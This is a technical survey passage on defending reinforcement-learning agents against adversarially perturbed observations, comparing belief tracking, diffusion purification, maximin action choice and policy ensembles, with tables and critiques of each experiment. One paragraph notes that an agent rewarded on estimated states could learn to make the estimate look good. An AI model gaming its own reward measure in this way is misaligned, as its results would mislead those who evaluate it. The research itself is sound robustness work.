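In the Heaven-Hell task, one exit is worth 1 and the other −1, and a priest can reveal which is which. A QMDP agent that stands at the fork and considers both arrangements equally likely values each exit at (1 − 1)/2 = 0. It values stepping away at γ² = 0.98 when γ is 0.99, because an agent that saw the true state could step back, return and take the exit worth 1 in either arrangement. The QMDP agent therefore steps away. Returning to the fork then has the highest value, so it goes back without having learned which exit is which. It repeats this forever and never visits the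 priest.

QMDP also sends the robot over the narrow bridge, because that bridge is worth more to an agent that can see its true state, wherever on the bank the robot might be.

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes the full solution, which treats the belief itself as the state and computes values for beliefs. This gives a trip to the priest its correct value, because the trip leads to a better belief. However, the planner has to search a far larger space.

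### Tracking every state the budget allows

Sun and Zheng's agent tracks the set of all true states that the perturbation budget permits. It doesn't assign them probabilities, because the adversary's strategy can change.

The first belief M₀ contains every state within ε of the first observation. After each action, the agent replaces the states in the belief with all the states they could lead to, then keeps only those within ε of the new observation:

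Mₜ₊₁ = {s′ : p(s′ | s, aₜ) > 0 for some s in Mₜ} ∩ {s′ within ε of the new observation}

Suppose a robot on a number line moves exactly 2 units to the right at each step, and the adversary can shift its reported position by up to 1.

| Step | True position | Reported position | Within the budget | Predicted from last belief | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5.8 | 4.8 to 6.8 | – | 4.8 to 6.8 |
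| 1 | 7 | 6.2 | 5.2 to 7.2 | 6.8 to 8.8 | 6.8 to 7.2 |
| 2 | 9 | 9.9 | 8.9 to 10.9 | 8.8 to 9.2 | 8.9 to 9.2 |

After two steps the belief is 0.3 wide, whereas a single report alone leaves a range of 2. The belief narrows less when motion is less predictable. If each move could be off by 0.3 in either direction, the belief after the first step would run from 6.5 to 7.2.

If the budget and the motion model are correct, this method never rules out the true state, whatever the adversary does. But it doesn't always narrow the belief. The belief narrowed in the table because the adversary changed the direction of its shift. If the adversary had added 0.8 every time and reported 5.8, 7.8 and 9.8, each prediction would have matched the next report's range exactly, and the belief would have stayed 2 wide. Sun and Zheng leave open the problem of how to design a strong attack on the agent's belief.

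### Learning the belief with a particle filter

Intersecting sets is easy on a line but infeasible when the state has many continuous coordinates. A particle filter instead approximates the belief with a limited number of guesses, called particles. It moves each particle forward according to the last action, then gives more weight to those consistent with the new observation.

Sun and Zheng use a particle-filter recurrent neural network. Each particle is a possible internal memory of the network, which learns from examples how to move and weight the particles. An output layer turns each particle into a prediction of the true state, so 30 particles give the agent 30 candidate states at each step. Unlike the exact set of possible states, these candidates may not include the true state.

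The estimator was trained on data from 30 episodes in which the agent and the attacker both acted at random. In deployment, the agent follows a trained policy that visits different states, and the attacker chooses its perturbations carefully, so the training data doesn't match the conditions in which the estimator is used.

The task was a ten-by-ten maze with a gold piece worth 200 points and a bomb that deducts 50. Each step moves the agent half a unit and loses it 1 point. A gradient attack could also shift each reported coordinate by half a unit. Under this attack, a clean-trained DQN agent averaged −53 points. The same network averaged 46 when it acted on a single estimate from the particle filter, compared with 157 without any attack. The filter improved the score, but the size of the gain is uncertain because the score's standard deviation was 134 over only ten episodes. Training the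 agent with the estimator and a pessimistic choice of actions raised the average to 176.

### Purifying images

Images allow recovery without past observations, because the game could never produce most perturbed images. Sun and Zheng give the example of a white bar in Pong whose brightness is always 236 out of 255. An attack that can change each pixel by up to 15 leaves the bar speckled with values from 221 to 251. An estimator that has learned what real screens look like can remove these speckles.

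Their estimator is a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. Its training has two parts:

1. A fixed procedure takes a clean image and adds a little Gaussian noise many times over, until only noise is left.
2. The network learns to reverse each of these steps, which requires it to learn which images are plausible.

An image generator starts from pure noise and runs all the reverse steps. To purify an observation, Sun and Zheng start from the perturbed image and run only a few, so that the network removes the perturbation and keeps the scene. They trained the network on 30 episodes of unattacked play. In one of their two versions, they first add a little random noise to the perturbed image, which helps cover the adversary's chosen pattern with the type of noise the network is trained to remove.

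On Pong, purifying the observations recovered nearly all of the lost score without any change to the policy. Under PA-AD attacks with a budget of 15/255, a DQN agent lost every game 0–21. The same clean-trained network scored 18.8 when it received purified images, so almost all of the loss was mismatch loss. Adding pessimism and further training raised the score only to 19.3.

Sun and Zheng chose some settings based on the attack, although they describe the method as not needing to know the attack budget, since extra reverse steps take time but don't reduce the score. They used 10 reverse steps for the two smaller budgets and 30 for the largest. For the faster version on Pong, they chose separate test settings for each attack and budget.

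The main practical drawback is that the diffusion model is slow. SA-DQN processed 502 frames of Pong per second, while the agent with the full diffusion model processed 6.6. Progressive distillation, which repeatedly trains a new network to do two reverse steps in one, raised the diffusion agent's rate to 93, but the resulting agent was less stable on Pong.

Purification also relies on the perturbed observation looking unrealistic. If the adversary shows the agent a realistic image of a different state, as attacks such as those in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) aim to do, purification has nothing to remove. It also suits the maze poorly, because a shifted pair of coordinates is usually another valid position, and the agent can detect the shift only from its history.

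### Denoising with a memory

A robot's joint angles and speeds lie between these two cases. A perturbed set of readings may look slightly implausible by itself and more so given what came before. *DMBP* (Yang and Xu, 2024) uses both clues in a diffusion model. The model takes the noisy reading, the last action and its own four most recent estimates, and removes the noise in at most ten steps. It runs this process 50 times in parallel and passes the average to the policy.

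The denoiser is designed for offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data and can't try anything out. An adversary can't interact with such an agent during training, so methods like ATLA are not available. The same denoiser works with any policy trained on that data.

The table shows results for Diffusion Q-learning, one of five offline algorithms tested. A score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert. "Expert" data come from a well-trained agent, and "mixed" data from the training history of a mediocre one. Each pair lists the score without the denoiser, then the score with it.

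| Task and data | Noise scale | No noise | Gaussian noise | MAD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, expert | 0.05 | 93 | 5 / 75 | 4 / 63 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed | 0.10 | 48 | 30 / 46 | 22 / 35 |
| Hopper, expert | 0.05 | 105 | 38 / 85 | 37 / 37 |
| Hopper, mixed | 0.10 | 96 | 26 / 86 | 10 / 38 |
| Walker2d, expert | 0.10 | 110 | 93 / 109 | 37 / 88 |
| Walker2d, mixed | 0.15 | 93 | 19 / 91 | 7 / 66 |

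The denoiser recovered most of the score lost to random noise in every row. It recovered less of the score lost to the attack, and none of it on Hopper with expert data. The attack was also weak, since it just tried 20 random perturbations at each step and kept the one that changed the action most. Yang and Xu compared the 20 candidates after denoising, so the attack did take the defence into account, but they didn't test a learned adversary.

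Smoothing sometimes made the denoiser unnecessary. RORL, an offline method that smooths both the policy and its Q-function, scored 89 on Walker2d with mixed data at the highest noise level, with or without the denoiser. On HalfCheetah with expert data, however, mild noise cut RORL's score from 109 to 15, and the denoiser raised it to 56.

Standard training would give the denoiser true earlier states from the recorded data, but in use it receives its own earlier estimates, so small errors feed into later estimates and grow. Yang and Xu instead run the denoiser for several steps in a row during training, feeding each estimate into the next step and penalising the error at every step. On Hopper with expert data, a denoiser trained in the standard way got worse under noise as training went on. Training over six consecutive steps prevented this, and longer sequences brought no further benefit.

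The method can also fill in missing readings. Yang and Xu hid between one and five of the robots' 11 or 17 coordinates, and agents trained on mixed data performed almost as well as they did with complete readings.

Some of the denoiser's requirements may be hard to meet outside a simulator. The derivation assumes that the agent knows the first state exactly, and the tests with hidden coordinates also begin with a complete reading. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025) reports that a simple use of the denoiser depends on true initial states and performs poorly when readings have an unknown offset. Like the constant shift on the number line, an offset stays the same from step to step, so the agent may not be able to detect it from history alone. The paper therefore forecasts the state separately and subtracts the estimated offset before denoising.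 It also notes that a developer has to set the number of denoising steps by hand for each type and size of noise. *ADG* (2025) adds that the denoiser needs clean training data, which a developer may not have if the same faulty sensors recorded the training set.

### Training the policy on recovered states

A recovered state is only an estimate of the true state. Suppose the robot at the river can estimate its state well enough to cross the narrow bridge with probability p. The average return there is 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10, which exceeds the wide bridge's 6 only if p is above 0.8. A policy trained on true states takes the narrow bridge even when p is lower. Averaging several guesses can be even worse, because if the robot could be on either the left bridge or the right one, the average position is in the water between them.

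The natural remedy is matched training with the estimator included, so that the policy learns from recovered states that contain the estimator's errors. Ozan and colleagues did this in 2025 for a simulated chaotic flow governed by the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes phenomena such as unstable flame fronts. The agent controls eight actuators that push on the flow, and it must bring the flow to rest with little actuation.

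The estimator comes from data assimilation, the family of methods that weather forecasters use to combine models with measurements. An ensemble Kalman filter runs 50 copies of an approximate model from slightly different starting points. The spread of the copies indicates how uncertain the prediction is, so it serves as P in the correction formula above. When readings arrive, the filter corrects every copy. A DDPG agent uses the average of the copies both to act and to learn.

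An ordinary DDPG agent acting directly on sensor readings could not stabilise the flow with fewer than eight sensors, even when the readings were exact. With the estimator, the agent needed only three sensors, although the readings had 10 percent noise and arrived only at every tenth step. Its returns were close to those of an agent that observed the whole flow without noise. The ordinary agent had no memory, so a recurrent network might have closed part of this gap. The estimator also had a good model, either a coarser version of the true equation or a network trained on complete true states. It needed more sensors in more chaotic flows.

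Ozan and colleagues found that if the reward came from the true state while the critic scored the estimated one, the critic's training became unstable whenever the two states differed. They therefore computed the reward from the estimate as well. True-state critics can still succeed because their input includes the state that determines the reward. When a critic receives only the estimate, the same input can be followed by different rewards. An agent rewarded for estimated results could learn to make the estimate look good. That didn't happen here, as the agent also earned high returns when the researchers measured the true flow.

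Consistency is also why Sun and Zheng store purified versions of the true images, since a diffusion model slightly alters even an unperturbed image. At all three budgets they tested on Pong, purifying the true image and the perturbed image brought them closer together.

Neither experiment shows how much training on recovered states improves the policy. Ozan and colleagues didn't test a clean-trained policy with their estimator. Sun and Zheng did, but the agent they compared it with was both retrained on recovered states and made to choose its actions pessimistically. On Pong the two scores were so close that retraining can't have added much. In the maze the gap was 130 points, and either the retraining or the pessimism could account for it.

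## What if the agent picks the action that is best in the worst possible true state?

Instead of relying on a single recovered state, an agent can consider every true state that its observation allows and choose the action whose worst outcome among them is least bad. This is the maximin rule:

a = argmaxₐ min over s in B(ŝ) of Q(s, a)

B(ŝ) is the set of states within the perturbation budget of the observation ŝ, so it contains every true state that could have produced that observation. The rule uses no probabilities, so the agent doesn't have to guess the adversary's strategy.

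Sun and Zheng apply the rule in training as well as in deployment. Their agents withstand much larger perturbations than smoothed agents do, which Sun and Zheng attribute partly to removing the mismatch between training and deployment. Their experiments support the robustness claim much better than this explanation.

### Adding the rule to a finished network

In *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Everett, Lütjens and How (2020) used the maximin rule only at deployment. They trained a DQN agent on true states in the usual way and did not change its weights afterwards. Their method, CARRL, calculates a guaranteed lower bound on each action's Q-value over B(ŝ), using the same kind of layer-by-layer ranges as smoothing methods. The agent then takes the action with the highest lower bound.

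On a pole-balancing task with a maximum of 200 steps, a gradient attack cut the DQN agent's average from 200 steps to 105, and CARRL restored it to 200. CARRL's extra calculation raised the time per decision from 0.24 to 0.68 milliseconds.

The agent has to assume a budget for the adversary, which may differ from the real one. The best assumed budget was close to the real one under attack but smaller under uniform noise, since random errors rarely reach their maximum. Reward fell steeply when the assumed budget was much too large. In a simulation where a robot had to get past a pedestrian, the largest assumed budget made the robot run away and never reach its goal, even though its observations were exact.

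Everett and colleagues give two reasons for this excessive caution. The calculated limits become looser as the assumed budget grows. Very cautious actions can also take the robot into states far from those it trained on, where its Q-values are unreliable. This second problem is a mismatch between training and deployment in the states the agent visits, not in its observations, and training with the maximin rule might solve it.

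They also tested the rule on Pong, with an adversary that moved the ball down by up to seven pixels. Purification can't undo this change, because the altered screen is still a valid one. For each possible shift, the agent evaluated the screen with the ball moved back up by that amount, and then it took the maximin action. It recovered much of the lost score, and did best when the assumed shift was about as large as the real one. However, the agent was given the exact type of change in advance.

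CARRL also certifies how much worse its chosen action can be than the best action in the true state. But it measures this difference with Q-values from training on true states, which can greatly understate the reward lost through repeated mistakes, as in the three-state example.

### Training with the rule

The basic algorithm of Sun and Zheng corrects those values by letting the agent train under attack. It keeps a table of Q-values for true states, starts them all at zero, and repeats six steps:

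1. **Work out the agent's policy.** For every observation, π(ŝ) is the maximin action under the current Q-table.
2. **Work out the adversary's policy.** For every true state, ν(s) is the observation in B(s) that minimises Q(s, π(ŝ)), the value of the agent's response.
3. **Perturb the state.** The agent receives ŝ = ν(s).
4. **Act.** The agent takes π(ŝ), or occasionally a random action in order to explore.
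5. **Record the result.** The simulator returns the reward R and the next true state s′.
6. **Update the table.** Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [R + γ Q(s′, π(ν(s′))) − Q(s, a)]

Here α is the step size. In the last step, ordinary Q-learning would use the highest Q-value at s′, as if the agent could see s′. This algorithm instead uses the Q-value at s′ of the action the agent would take after the adversary perturbed s′. The Q-values are for true states, which the simulator supplies. At deployment, the agent only makes the maximin choice, which doesn't require the true state.

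To see a decision and an update, suppose the robot at the river can stand at one of three places on the bank, and its reading may be off by one place. The narrow bridge starts at the centre, and the wide bridge lies further to the right. The current Q-table is:

| True position | Go straight ahead | Walk to the wide bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Left | −10 | 5 |
| Centre | 10 | 6 |
| Right | −10 | 7 |

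The sensor reports "centre". An ordinary agent looks only at the centre row and goes straight ahead, which ends in the river if it is actually to the left or right. The maximin agent compares the worst value in each column, −10 for going straight and 5 for the wide bridge, and walks to the bridge. It does the same if the report is "left" or "right", because it could then be in the reported position or the centre, so the adversary can't change its choice.

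Suppose the robot reached the centre from an earlier state s by taking an action a with no reward. With γ = 0.99, training on true states would have given that action a value of 0.99 × 10 = 9.9. The new target is 0.99 × 6 = 5.94, because the robot will walk to the wide bridge. With a step size of 0.1, the first update lowers the value to 9.9 + 0.1 × (5.94 − 9.9) = 9.504, and repeated updates bring it down towards 5.94. Earlier decisions can then account for the robot not using the narrow bridge.

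### When caution costs too much

The maximin rule ignores how likely each state is. If there is no adversary and the sensor is right 95 percent of the time, going straight ahead after a report of "centre" has an average return of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9. The maximin robot still takes the wide bridge, for a return of about 6. If the wide bridge is closed and the only alternative is to wait, which has a return of 0, the robot never crosses, even with a sensor that is right 999 times in 1,000.

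The rule also never randomizes between actions. In the three-state example, every observation leaves the same three states possible, so a maximin agent has to stay every time or move every time. From state 1, that earns 0 or 33.7, whereas deciding by coin flip earns 50. So maximin is not always the best protection against an adversary, even for an agent without memory.

Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, call maximin methods overly conservative, and their tests of CARRL support this. On Pong without an attack, CARRL scored 13, while every other agent scored 21. Under a gradient attack, it scored 6 and the undefended agent scored −19, so its caution helped there. On a highway driving task under the MAD attack, CARRL did worse than the undefended agent, scoring 4.9 against 13.6, although both scores varied widely.

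Their own method replaces the worst case with a weighted average. It adds a penalty to training that estimates how much reward the agent will miss because the true state may not be the observed one:

δ(ŝ) = R(ŝ, a) − Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + γ · (expected δ at the next observation)

The belief b covers states near ŝ. In the more refined version, each candidate state s gets a score equal to how much the observation ŝ changes the agent's behaviour in s, divided by how much the most disruptive observation available in s would change it. If an adversary in s could have done far more damage with another observation, it probably wouldn't have shown ŝ, so s gets a low score. The weight of s is proportional to e raised to its score.

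The scores lie roughly between 0 and 1, so no candidate can have more than about 2.7 times the weight of another. The belief is therefore close to a plain average, with moderately more weight on states where the observation would be harmful. With this belief, the agent avoided the loss on Pong, scoring 21 both without an attack and under the gradient attack. On four simulated robots under PA-AD attacks, it earned 8 to 27 percent more than WocaR. Belaire and colleagues trained five policies per method and tested each for 50 episodes. They trained each PA-AD adversary for only 500 episodes, so stronger adversaries may exist. They did not compare the method with pessimistic Q-learning.

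### What the performance bound guarantees

Sun and Zheng proved a limit on how much reward the maximin policy can lose. The proof covers a simplified version of their algorithm, which knows the environment's probabilities and updates the whole Q-table at once. Let Q* be the optimal Q-function without an adversary, and Qₙ the value under attack of the policy after n rounds. As n grows, the largest difference between the two is at most

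(1 + γ) / (1 − γ)² · Δ

Δ = 2εγ · (l_r + l_p · |S| · R_max / (1 − γ))

Here |S| is the number of states and R_max is the largest reward for one step. The theorem assumes that rewards and transition probabilities change by at most l_r and l_p, respectively, per unit of distance between states. The factor 2ε appears because the true state and the worst state the agent considers are each within ε of the observation, so they can be up to 2ε apart.

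With γ = 0.99, the multiplier in front of Δ is 1.99 / 0.0001 = 19,900. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, no policy can lose more than 100 times R_max, so the bound is informative only when Δ is below about 0.5 percent of R_max. Even if the transition probabilities were the same in every state, the bound would be informative only if the reward changed by no more than about 0.25 percent of R_max over a distance of ε.

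Most environments in this field are far outside that range. In a maze with a finite number of cells and no randomness, if two cells within ε of each other lead to different next cells, the probability of reaching one of those next cells jumps from 0 to 1, so l_p · ε is at least 1. The bound then exceeds R_max by a factor of almost four million times the number of cells. In a continuous maze, |S| is infinite, so the formula gives no finite bound.

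The theorem establishes that the loss shrinks in proportion to ε when the environment is smooth enough. But it doesn't show how much of the mismatch loss the method recovers, because it compares the policy with an unattacked agent and therefore includes the unavoidable loss too.

The theorem also doesn't prove that training converges. In ordinary Q-learning, the values converge because an exact update reduces the largest difference between any two Q-tables to at most γ times its previous value. Sun and Zheng constructed two tables that the maximin update can move further apart. The tables differ by at most 10 but lead to different maximin actions, and after one update they differ by 11γ, which is 10.89 when γ is 0.99. The values may still converge in a particular task, but there is no general guarantee.

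### From the table to deep networks

For larger problems, Sun and Zheng replaced the table with a DQN and the perturbation set with a narrower belief M. BP-DQN is for tasks whose state is a few coordinates, and its belief is the 30 candidate states from a particle filter. DP-DQN is for images, and its belief is four purified versions of the screen. Its slow version uses the full diffusion model, and its fast version uses a distilled one. All three agents start from a DQN trained on clean states and train for another million frames under simulated gradient attacks.

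The deep versions depart from the basic algorithm in two ways. First, their target is

R + γ · maxₐ′ min over m in M of Q(m, a′)

where M should be the belief about the next state. (The printed pseudocode uses the belief about the current one, presumably by mistake.) The basic algorithm used the worst case only to choose the next action and then valued that action in the true state. The deep versions use the worst-case value itself. In the river example, the target falls from 0.99 × 6 to 0.99 × 5. Such differences can add up: if the worst candidate is always worth 1 less than the true state, the Q-values end up 99 too low when γ is 0.99. An equal shortfall everywhere wouldn't change which action ranks first, but an unequal one can make the agent avoid any situation where its belief is wide.

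The other change is to the adversary used in training. In the basic algorithm, it responds to the agent's actual maximin policy, but in the pseudocode for the deep versions, it attacks an agent that takes the action with the highest Q-value, without maximin. The training attack is therefore probably weaker than one designed against the whole system.

### Results in the maze

The table shows average rewards in the maze with the gold and the bomb, where the agent loses 1 point per step. The attacks used a budget of 0.5, the distance the agent moves in one step. The MinBest attack makes the best action look as unattractive as possible.

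| Agent | No attack | Gradient attack | MinBest | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 157 | −53 | 98 | −36 |
| SA-DQN | 21 | −100 | −100 | −68 |
| WocaR-DQN | −63 | −63 | −63 | −63 |
| RADIAL-DQN | −100 | −96 | −100 | −100 |
| BP-DQN | 163 | 176 | 114 | 177 |

An average of −100 means the agent wandered for the full 100 steps in every episode without reaching the gold or the bomb. BP-DQN usually found the gold under every attack.

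It scores higher under two of the attacks than without one, but this is not evidence that attacks help. The score without an attack comes from an agent trained for a budget of 0.1, and each score averages only ten episodes with random starting positions.

BP-DQN's lead over plain DQN is also uncertain under MinBest, where both scores have standard deviations above 110. The DQN entry, including its standard deviation, is identical at budgets of 0.1 and 0.5, so one of the two may be a copying error.

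### Results on Atari games

The next table shows scores on two Atari games, with no attack and under PA-AD attacks at two budgets. All DP-DQN results come from agents trained at a budget of 1/255.

| Agent | Pong, no attack | Pong, 1/255 | Pong, 15/255 | Freeway, no attack | Freeway, 1/255 | Freeway, 15/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 21.0 | −18.2 | −21.0 | 34.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SA-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | −20.0 | 30.0 | 20.1 | 0.0 |
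| WocaR-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | −21.0 | 31.2 | 24.9 | 21.6 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | −19.0 | 33.4 | 33.4 | 21.6 |
| DP-DQN, full diffusion | 19.9 | 19.9 | 19.3 | 28.8 | 28.6 | 28.8 |
| DP-DQN, fast | 20.8 | 18.6 | 18.2 | 31.2 | 30.8 | 28.9 |

At the large budget on Pong, DP-DQN won almost every point, while the smoothed agents lost almost every point. At the small budget, smoothing did slightly better than DP-DQN on Pong, and RADIAL did better than DP-DQN on Freeway with or without an attack. DP-DQN is therefore mainly a defence against large pixel changes. It can still fail against other image attacks. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* reports scores of about −21 on Pong under attacks that alter what the screen depicts.

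Sun and Zheng explain that in the large-budget Freeway tests, WocaR's agent always moved forward, whatever the screen showed, and that this alone earns about 21 points. By that standard, DP-DQN gained about 7 points from responding to the screen.

Without an attack, the full-diffusion agent scored about 1 point lower than plain DQN on Pong and 5 points lower on Freeway. The fast version scored 0.2 and 2.8 points lower. The diffusion model's slowness is a bigger drawback. BP-DQN doesn't need a diffusion model, but it still ran slower than SA-DQN in the maze, at 192 frames per second compared with 607.

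Training took about 9 hours for BP-DQN and 3 for SA-DQN in the maze, counting the belief model and the initial DQN. On Pong, it took about 50 hours for full-diffusion DP-DQN, 43 for the fast version and 38 for SA-DQN.

### Was the mismatch the cause?

Sun and Zheng noticed that SA-DQN and WocaR did worse than plain DQN in the maze even without an attack. They conjecture that the causes were loose estimates of the range of the network's outputs and the mismatch between true and perturbed states.

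Something about the smoothing must have caused that result, because the mismatch explains it poorly. Without an attack, SA-DQN chose its actions from true states in both training and testing, yet it scored 21 while DQN scored 157. Under attack, DQN had the full mismatch and still outscored SA-DQN in all three attack columns of the maze table.

Loose ranges could be the reason, but smoothing may be unsuitable for this maze even with exact ranges. With a budget of 0.5, the penalty pushes the agent towards the same action at positions up to a full step apart, even though a wall or the bomb may make the best direction differ between them. An agent that applies the penalty everywhere may walk in one direction regardless of its position, which fits the scores of −100.

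On Pong, the evidence also points away from training, because purified images alone restored nearly all of the clean-trained DQN's score.

Pessimism should matter little on Pong if, as Li and colleagues assume, small perturbations don't change which action is best. If one action is best in every candidate state, it also has the best worst case, so the maximin rule and the ordinary rule give the same choice.

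The maze is the more promising place to look for an effect of the mismatch. Sun and Zheng compared the complete method with two partial versions, under gradient attack in the maze and PA-AD on Pong:

| Version | Maze, budget 0.5 | Pong, budget 15/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin only | −71 | −21.0 |
| Recovered state only | 46 | 18.8 |
| Both | 176 | 19.3 |

They conclude that both ideas are needed. But their "maximin only" agent was the finished BP-DQN or DP-DQN agent, which they tested with random samples from the perturbation set in place of the belief it had trained with. The agent had learned to act on a few plausible candidates and then received a wide spread of unlikely ones. Because of this mismatch between training and deployment, the low scores don't show how well an agent would do if it trained and acted on the wide set.

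The "recovered state only" agent was the clean-trained DQN, without the retraining or the pessimistic rule. In the maze it also received one estimate instead of BP-DQN's 30 candidates, which is a third possible reason for its lower score.

CARRL adds the maximin rule to a DQN trained only on true states. It recovered all the lost reward on the pole task, so the rule can work without matched training. But the attack was weak and the budget small. In a maze with larger errors, a cautious agent is more likely to enter states that it rarely saw in training.

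Another experiment by Sun and Zheng shows that training on true states can help. They retrained BP-DQN, storing the average of the candidate states in the replay buffer instead of the true state. This brought the training data closer to what a deployed agent has. At a budget of 0.1, the reward fell from 163 to 102 without an attack, from 165 to 102 under the gradient attack and from 172 to 79 under PA-AD. On Freeway, the same change lowered DP-DQN's reward by about 1 to 3 points at budgets up to 3/255.

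They call the loss small, which is fair for Freeway but not for the maze. The maze scores had standard deviations of 109 to 125 over ten episodes, so the size of the loss is uncertain. Its direction agrees with the results for true-state critics. A Q-function can benefit from true states as long as the agent chooses its actions from the perturbed observations it will see in deployment.

### An experiment that would isolate the cause

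A test of the mismatch must change only how the agent trains. The table lays out such a test for the maze and includes two existing scores that nearly fit its cells.

| Where actions come from in training | Tested with the best average value | Tested with maximin |
|---|---|---|
| True states | 46, with a single estimate | missing |
| Beliefs from perturbed observations | missing | 176 |

All agents would start from the same clean-trained DQN, train for the same additional million frames, and use the same frozen particle filter in the test. When the agent sees the true state, its belief contains only that state, so both rules choose the same action and one trained agent can fill the top row. The bottom row needs two agents, each trained with the rule it will use in the test. Every agent's Q-function would score true states, as in the basic algorithm, so that the deep versions' extra pessimism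 doesn't affect the comparison.

If the mismatch is the main cause, each agent in the bottom row should do much better than the one above it. If pessimism is the main cause, the right-hand agent should do better in both rows. If only the bottom right-hand agent does well, the method needs both. Sun and Zheng mention choosing the action with the best average as an alternative to maximin, but report no results for it.

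If the bottom row does perform best, a further comparison could change only the data collection or only the update target, since the mismatch enters training through both. Nakanishi and colleagues found that acting only on true states during data collection was enough to ruin VALT's robustness on Ant.

The experiment would also need more episodes. The "recovered state only" score had a standard deviation of 134, so its average over ten episodes has a standard error of about 42 points. With 200 episodes, the standard error would be below 10. Several training runs per cell would show how much the agents vary. Each agent should face an adversary trained against its complete system, including the particle filter. Testing every agent on exact observations too would show whether a low score under attack comes from fragility or from failing to learn the maze.

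## What if deployment brings perturbations unlike those in training?

Matched training removes the mismatch only for the perturbation model it assumes. If deployment brings larger errors, persistent errors, or images altered in some other way, the agent may do no better than one trained on clean observations, and sometimes does worse.

Suppose the robot at the river trained with an independent error in each reading and learned to compare several readings, which raises its average return on the narrow bridge to 8. The deployed sensor makes errors of the same size, but each error lasts for the whole crossing. Comparing readings doesn't help with these errors, so the robot averages 2 on the narrow bridge, compared with 6 on the wide one. The mismatch loss is 4, even though the robot trained on perturbed observations with the right budget.

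Robustness sometimes extends to larger errors than those in training, as it did for DP-DQN on Pong when the pixel changes were much larger. Purification removes strong speckle in much the same way as faint speckle, but a smoothing penalty does not constrain the policy's behavior outside the perturbation budget used in training.

### Errors that persist over time

Most tests let the adversary push a reading as far as possible in one direction and then, a step later, as far as possible in the other. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, argue that real disturbances rarely behave like this, since wind that blows from one direction now will probably blow from a similar direction a moment later. They therefore limit the perturbation pₜ at step t in two ways:

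‖pₜ‖ ≤ ε

‖pₜ₊₁ − pₜ‖ ≤ ε̄

The first limit, ε, is the usual budget for the perturbation's size, and the second, ε̄, restricts how much the perturbation can change from one step to the next. Most of the experiments set ε̄ to ε/5, so an adversary needs at least ten steps to move from one extreme to the other. If ε̄ is 2ε or more, the second limit has no effect.

An adversary that obeys both limits can't do more damage than the best adversary that obeys only the first, the ordinary budget. Yet when the researchers attacked a WocaR agent, its reward rose as they loosened the second limit beyond 0.02. They explain that a strong attack is easier to find when there are fewer perturbations to choose from. The result is partly evidence that earlier tests were too weak, because the ordinary budget already allowed these attacks.

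Their defence, GRAD, is the game-theoretic method described earlier, which trains growing collections of agents and adversaries against mixtures of each other. Both limits on the adversaries start at zero and grow during the first half of training, much like the noise in NoisyAgent's curriculum. GRAD needs no feedback after deployment, but its designers have to choose the limits beforehand.

Under coupled attacks, GRAD averaged 45 percent more reward than the strongest competing method. The competitors included PA-ATLA agents that had trained against a coupled adversary, so training against the same type of perturbation can't fully explain GRAD's lead. The table also shows a test that applied the second limit to the average of the last ten perturbations.

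| Task | PA-ATLA | WocaR | GRAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2334 | 2256 | 2869 |
| Walker2d | 2137 | 2619 | 3134 |
| HalfCheetah | 3669 | 4228 | 4439 |
| Ant | 2689 | 3229 | 3617 |
| Humanoid | 1573 | 2017 | 2736 |

GRAD leads on every task, by 5 percent on HalfCheetah and 36 percent on Humanoid. Some of this lead may come from longer training, since GRAD trained for 10 to 20 million simulator steps and the ATLA agents for 2 to 10 million.

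Liang and colleagues also proved that GRAD reaches an approximate equilibrium when episodes are finite and there are finitely many actions. This is because each round before equilibrium adds a new policy to one of the collections, and only finitely many policies exist. The proof doesn't cover the tasks in the table because their actions are continuous.

Robustness carried over less well to changed physics. When the researchers restricted HalfCheetah's back actuators, GRAD's reward fell from 6047 to 1369. Two agents designed for changed physics did even worse, scoring 768 and 1143.

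### Choosing among policies during deployment

A single policy has to be cautious all the time if it might ever face a strong attack. In *Beyond Worst-case Attacks*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) instead prepare several policies and let the deployed agent find out which works best. In the bridge example, one policy would take the narrow bridge and another the wide one. The agent would settle on the first if its sensor were good, earning 10, and on the second if it were under attack, earning 6.

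Their method, PROTECTED, starts each episode by drawing a policy π at random according to a weight ω(π). At the end, it records the episode's total reward R and calculates a score for every policy:

R̂(π) = R / ω(π) for the policy it used, and 0 for the others

Each policy's new weight is proportional to exp(η · sum of its scores so far), where η sets the speed of learning. When the agent uses a policy, the policy's score is its reward divided by its current weight, which makes up for how rarely the agent tries it. If a policy with weight 0.2 earns 100, its score is 500, which is right on average because the agent uses that policy in only one episode in five.

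With K policies, T episodes of H steps and at most 1 point per step, the agent's expected average shortfall compared with the best single policy in the set is at most

2H · √(K ln K / T)

For five policies and 800 episodes, this is 20 percent of the largest possible return, and reducing it to 1 percent would take about 320,000 episodes. In the experiments, the agent did much better than this guarantee, identifying the best of its five policies within 800 episodes.

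The set also has to contain a good response to whatever attack occurs. Training therefore adds policies one at a time, each together with an adversary, and searches for an attack that the new policy handles well but every existing policy handles badly. The adversary doesn't simply minimise reward, because an attack that defeats every policy, including the new one, would give no reason to add it.

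A small set of policies isn't always enough. Liu and colleagues constructed a problem with two states and two actions in which any set of fewer than 2^H policies, where H is the number of steps in an episode, is far from optimal against some attack. For 20-step episodes, 2^H is more than a million. In their robot tasks, however, three policies were enough to beat earlier methods.

The table compares PROTECTED with WocaR. In each pair of numbers, the first is the reward without an attack and the second is the lowest reward across uniform noise, Robust Sarsa and two types of learned adversary.

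| Task | WocaR | PROTECTED |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3616 / 2390 | 3652 / 2526 |
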